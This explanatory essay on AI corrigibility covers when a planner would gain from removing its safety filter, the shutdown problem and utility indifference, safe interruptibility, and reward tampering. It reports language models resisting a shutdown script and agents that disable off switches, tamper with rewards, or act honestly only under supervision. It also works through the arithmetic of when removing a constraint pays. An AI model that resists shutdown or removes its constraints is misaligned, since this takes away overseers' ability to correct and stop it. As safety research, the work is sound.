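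Most human kindness has developed among people of roughly equal ability, who can reward, punish or avoid each other. How people treat animals is a better guide to what happens when one side is far more capable. Many people love their pets, and many countries ban cruelty to animals. People also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after a life in crowded sheds. Few of the people who eat the meat want animals to suffer, but they rarely see the sheds, and people feel much more compassion for a suffering animal in front of them than for a statistic.

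A large gap in capability would also give a kind agent more ways to satisfy its kindness. Someone who hates to see a friend unhappy can help, offer comfort or look away. A far more capable agent might be able to alter the friend's brain so that the friend was never unhappy again. People have rarely had to choose between helping others and changing them until they no longer need help, so human compassion provides little evidence about which an agent with similar drives would choose.

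## Would a capable planner leave the constraint in place?

The safety proofs for filters treat the filter as part of the fixed dynamics, so the planner can affect the machine only through its proposals. But a real filter is a program on a computer, with sensors, a power supply and people who maintain it. If the planner's actions can affect any of these, the filter's condition becomes part of the state, like the machine's position. Some sequence of actions may then lead from "filter working" to "filter off", after which nothing replaces an unsafe proposal. A reward function has the same weakness because it is also stored in a computer's memory.

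An engineer can define the loss of the filter as a failure, so that the filter blocks any action that could lead to its own loss. This works only if the filter's model includes every way the filter could stop working. For the cart, the model would have to cover the computer, the building and the maintenance staff as well as the track.

### When removing a constraint pays

Suppose a planner earns 1.0 per step with its filter in place and could earn 1.2 without it. Removing the filter costs 5, once. With discount factor γ, the extra reward is worth

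0.2 + 0.2γ + 0.2γ² + … = 0.2 / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.99, the extra reward is worth 20, so removing the constraint leaves the planner 15 better off. If γ is 0.9, the extra reward is worth 2, and removal leaves the planner 3 worse off. The break-even point is γ = 0.96. Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count in the planner's calculation, a planner that looks 100 steps ahead has an incentive to remove the constraint, and one that looks 10 steps ahead does not.

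A more skilful planner may also find a way to remove the filter with a smaller loss of reward. If the loss is 1.5, removal increases its total discounted reward even when γ is 0.9. Or the planner may earn more once the filter is gone. If it could earn 1.6 per step without the filter, the gain at γ = 0.9 would be 6, which exceeds the original loss.

Suppose the operators shut the planner down for good after a failed attempt to remove the filter. With γ = 0.99, failure forfeits future rewards worth 100, so removal is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 87.5 percent. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers this threshold only to about 84 percent, because a longer horizon increases the possible loss along with the gain. A stricter filter has a much larger effect: if the planner received only 0.2 per step under the filter, a 21 percent chance of success would be enough. The planner therefore has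 the least reason to remove a filter that interferes as little as possible.

These sums show when a planner that maximises reward would gain from removing its constraint. Whether a particular planner would try also depends on what it has learned to pursue.

### How general is the incentive?

Some researchers argue that most goals would give a planner a reason to resist constraints. Much of their work concerns the off switch, because a machine that is off can no longer pursue its goal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, makes the argument by swapping rewards. Suppose a trained planner's reward function favours switching off in some new situation, because the off state scores 3 and another state scores 1. The planner can collect the 3 only once, but it could return to the other state repeatedly. If the two scores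 were swapped, a planner with a long enough horizon would stay on. Each reward function that favours shutdown can therefore be turned into one that doesn't, and the more states the planner can revisit, the more ways there are to do this. If all these functions are equally likely to come out of training, shutdown is unlikely.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one, and trained networks also generalise from familiar cases to new ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to related theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that we can't tell much about what an agent will do from what most rearrangements of its values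 would lead to. These objections seem right. The swap shows that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, but it does not show how likely resistance is.

Elliott Thornley proved a different theorem in 2024. Under six conditions, an agent will try to prevent its off button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change these preferences. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about harm will take it into account. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on the planner caring about what people want, not on the button.

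Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The models date from 2025, and confusion about the instructions may explain much of the result, because shutting down conflicted with their task. Whatever the cause, the models were able to interfere with the shutdown mechanism.

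### Learning to ignore an override

Even a planner that learns by trial and error need not learn to avoid interruptions, but it can. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, and the robot earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

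What it learns depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both learn an estimate Q of the future reward from each action in each state. After every step, they move this estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q of any action in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ · (the Q of the action that actually follows)

If we ignore discounting, Q-learning assigns being outside a value of 1, because carrying a box is the best action there, even if a person often prevents it. Sarsa averages over what actually happens and assigns it 0.5, so its robot stays indoors to sort boxes.

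Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if its policy approaches the best one for the uninterrupted task, however often people interrupt it. They prove that Q-learning has this property, as long as interruptions leave it enough opportunity to explore. Sarsa needs a small change to have it, which is to replace the forced action in its target with one drawn from the learner's own policy. They also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Great intelligence therefore doesn't by itself make an agent learn to avoid interruptions.

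They left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can easily be made safe in this way. This gap is important because developers usually use these methods to apply reinforcement learning to language models.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any override, including a filter that examines the planner's whole policy. Its *modified-action Markov decision process* adds to the usual model the probability that the machine carries out action a in state s when the planner's policy is π.

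The experiment tested four algorithms in a simulated world with a flawed reward function. In that world, the agent chooses to do a task either in simulation or for real, and then either completes it honestly or exploits the flaw. Completing it honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 for real. Before a real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

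Two further tests used small grids. In one, the agent could disable an off switch that might stop it on its way to a goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves would be random.

| Algorithm | Behaviour under supervision | Reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Tries to exploit the real task | −3 | No | Yes |
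| Virtual Sarsa | Tries to exploit the real task | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Exploits the simulation | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Is honest in simulation, exploits the real task | 3 | Yes | No |

*What each algorithm learned in Langlois and Everitt's tests.*

Virtual Sarsa learns from the actions its own policy would choose next, while Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions the machine carries out. Evolution strategies try many policies and favour those that receive the most reward. The Q-learning agent received the least reward here, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because its open attempts to exploit the flaw reveal that the reward function is wrong.

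The last two columns show that if an algorithm ignores changes to its actions, it leaves the off switch alone but also ignores the damage that whisky does to its control. To get the right behaviour in both cases, designers must decide which changes the learner should take into account. A learner whose records contain the action it proposed treats the override as part of the world and learns to anticipate it. Q-learning ignores the override if its records instead contain the action that the machine carried out.

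This complicates the case for training a planner with its filter on. A planner that learns from the filter's corrections makes better proposals, but it also learns that the filter affects its reward. That knowledge is harmless if the planner can't alter the filter, but otherwise it gives the planner a reason to interfere with it.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

A planner could also tamper with the rule that scores it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this in a grid where an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent's reward function wrongly favours rocks at first. A user corrects it if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles.

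An ordinary learner maximises whatever rewards it will receive, so it does best by making the function reward both rocks and diamonds and then collecting both. One remedy is to score the whole plan with the reward function the agent has now:

- ordinary: R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …
- current-reward: R₁(s₁) + R₁(s₂) + R₁(s₃) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the plan leads to, and R₁, R₂ and so on are the reward functions at each step. Suppose R₁ counts diamonds, and a plan would rewrite the reward function so that an empty goal area scores 1,000. The ordinary agent expects 1,000 per step, but the current-reward agent expects zero, because the plan delivers no diamonds. People reason similarly when they refuse a drug that would change what they want.

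However, this agent may have a reason to protect its reward function, because a different function would lead it to act differently later. In the grid, an agent that takes this into account avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, so it protects the substrate from correction as well as from tampering.

Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as if it would follow its current reward function forever, even though the function may change. Such an agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a change. In the grid it neither steps on the tiles nor avoids the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. The proof assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force later. The first assumption fails if, for example, other people read the function to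 decide whether to trust the agent. The agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

Neither design stops an agent from feeding its reward function false information. A self-driving car, for example, could exploit a fault in its satellite receiver to appear to have arrived. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world, so that a car that believes it is still in the garage would earn nothing from a false position. But the reward function must then interpret the agent's beliefs, and Byrnes describes the same difficulty with fixed brain circuits and learned concepts. A reward function that could interpret beliefs might no longer be simple.

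### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to design an agent that has no incentive to interfere with its off button. They wanted a utility function (a score for each outcome, which the agent maximises on average) that would make the agent:

1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. not prevent a press;
3. not cause a press;
4. build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
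5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Giving shutdown a fixed score doesn't work. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 points, shutdown is worth 4, and there is a 50 percent chance someone will press the button. Waiting is worth 7 on average, but the agent can get 9 by giving up 1 point to make sure nobody presses the button. If shutdown is worth 16 instead, the agent does best by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

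*Utility indifference*, a technique that Stuart Armstrong developed, adds a correction to the score for shutdown:

correction = E[normal utility if nobody presses] − E[shutdown utility if someone presses]

Both cases are now worth 10 on average. If the agent gives up 1 to prevent a press, both fall to 9, so it has no reason to prevent one. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this correction shuts down when someone presses the button and will not give up any value, however small, merely to change the probability of a press. Before a press, it acts exactly like an agent with the normal goal that believes nobody will ever press the button.

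Acting as if nobody will press the shutdown button causes two failures. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and making the machines obey the button would take slightly longer. The agent has no reason to spend the extra time, so it fails the fourth condition. It would also accept any loss of its own ability to shut down in return for any gain in its normal goal.

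In the other failure, the agent arranges for the button to be pressed when it has bad luck. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, when normal utility is 10. The correction then gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it prefers to build the arm, which violates the third condition. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever something went badly, so that people would press it.

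Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about what would have happened if the button had not been pressed might fix the coin problem. They find the construction problem harder, because an agent can't both ignore the button completely and make sacrifices to keep it working. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a naive version of the correction, calculated only once the agent has reached a state with a button, can leave the agent with an incentive to avoid such states. It is also unclear what shutting down should mean for an agent with a half-finished building and cranes in motion.

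### Later proposals

An agent might accept shutdown because it is uncertain about its own goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that its plan is bad. Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that its plan is worth 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, while letting a well-informed person decide is worth 6, because the person will stop the plan if it is bad.

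But if the person decides wrongly with probability e, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot prefers to go ahead once e exceeds 40 percent. A robot that is 95 percent sure of its plan will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. The planner therefore defers less as it becomes better informed than its overseer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even well-aligned agents to resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues argue that uncertainty doesn't help if the designers made a mistake in how the agent learns its goal. An agent that learns to maximise people's inner satisfaction might drug them and treat their objections as irrelevant.

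Byrnes has suggested giving an agent preferences about how it gets things done as well as about the outcome. Suppose one plan builds a factory under human supervision, and another takes control away from people for a year, builds the same factory and then hands control back. An agent that cares only about the final state is indifferent between them, but one that also wants people to remain in control throughout prefers the supervised plan. Such an agent might leave its off switch alone because removing it would take control away from people. However, nobody can write "people remain in control" as a short fixed rule. If it is a learned concept, the planner may find plans that fit the concept but don't serve its purpose. And if the agent weighs the preference against results, a valuable enough result can outweigh it.

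Thornley would instead train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, so that they gain nothing by prolonging their own operation. Thorstad objects that staying on is often useful. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. Thornley's agent would choose between these lengths at random, even if the longer game would let it collect far more coins. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes its own way of modifying an agent's goal, raises a more serious problem. Because the agent ignores how likely each length is, it can plan as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command, even when the chance is tiny.

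Another approach is to rank safety above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that the task cannot outweigh the other four. Nayebi proves that the agent stays correctable in a version of the off-switch game, and proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the agent learns the scores with some error. The guarantee depends on that error being small, including in situations the agent seeks out. Nayebi also proves that if an adversary can modify the agent, no algorithm can decide in general whether it will remain correctable.

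The agent's choice also depends on how much weight it gives the switch relative to the task. If the task adds at most 1 to its utility and losing the switch subtracts 1,000, the agent will accept up to a 0.1 percent risk of losing the switch to complete the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task, and uses utilities in which one consideration can be infinitely more important than another. But an agent that gave its switch absolute priority might spend all its time checking that the switch worked. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of AI shutdown, adds that absolute priority for stopping works only if the surroundings can handle a sudden stop.

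A final group of proposals makes shutdown the agent's goal. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson defend this approach in *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), and Vincent Conitzer proposed a version in March 2026. If such an agent escapes its other constraints, it should turn itself off instead of seeking power. The danger is that it will manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down whenever it can't do so itself. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem, but the agent's good behaviour then depends on people controlling its access to shutdown.

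### Isolation, ignorance or endorsement

Designers can try to keep the constraint physically or logically out of the planner's reach. Anderson's reference monitor, for example, had to be tamper-proof. *The Law of Stop* concludes that if designers cannot assure that a mechanism inside the agent will stop it, regulators should rely on outside gates and permissions that don't need the agent's cooperation. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable. How well it works depends largely on how the planner can affect the world. The cart's planner can only choose one of four speeds, so its filter can be almost out of reach, but an agent that writes software and advises its operators can influence the people who can switch the filter off.

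Soares and colleagues also consider it unwise to rely on restraining a system that has an incentive to resist. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. This is a good argument against using a filter to excuse a badly chosen goal, but a less convincing one against having a filter at all, because designers can rarely be sure what goal a planner has learned.

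A planner that does not represent its constraint cannot plan to remove it. This ignorance can protect the constraint from a small learner, but a capable planner with an accurate model of the world will probably represent the filter, because the filter affects what happens. Everitt and colleagues' indifferent agent is more promising because it doesn't need to be ignorant. It can predict that someone will change its reward function, but its objective gives it no reason to cause or prevent the change. The drawback, which the construction machinery illustrates, is that an indifferent planner also has no reason to repair the constraint if it breaks.

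A planner that endorses its constraint has a reason to leave it in place. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a safety layer that lets people change an agent's goal and gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer. The proof covers only environments without hostile forces strong enough to break the layer. Endorsement also helps where isolation is weakest, because an agent that wants to keep its filter will not try to persuade its operators to remove it.

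But then the simple substrate is no longer what controls the planner. One test is to change the planner's goal and leave the filter as it was. If the system still stays in its safe set, the filter is in control. If the planner now removes the filter, the system was previously safe because of the planner's goal, which was learned. A fixed reward function may have helped to produce that goal, but this would make it an influence on the planner, not a constraint. The filter can still help a planner whose goal favors keeping it by preventing mistakes that would work against that goal, much as Auto GCAS helps a pilot who wants to live.
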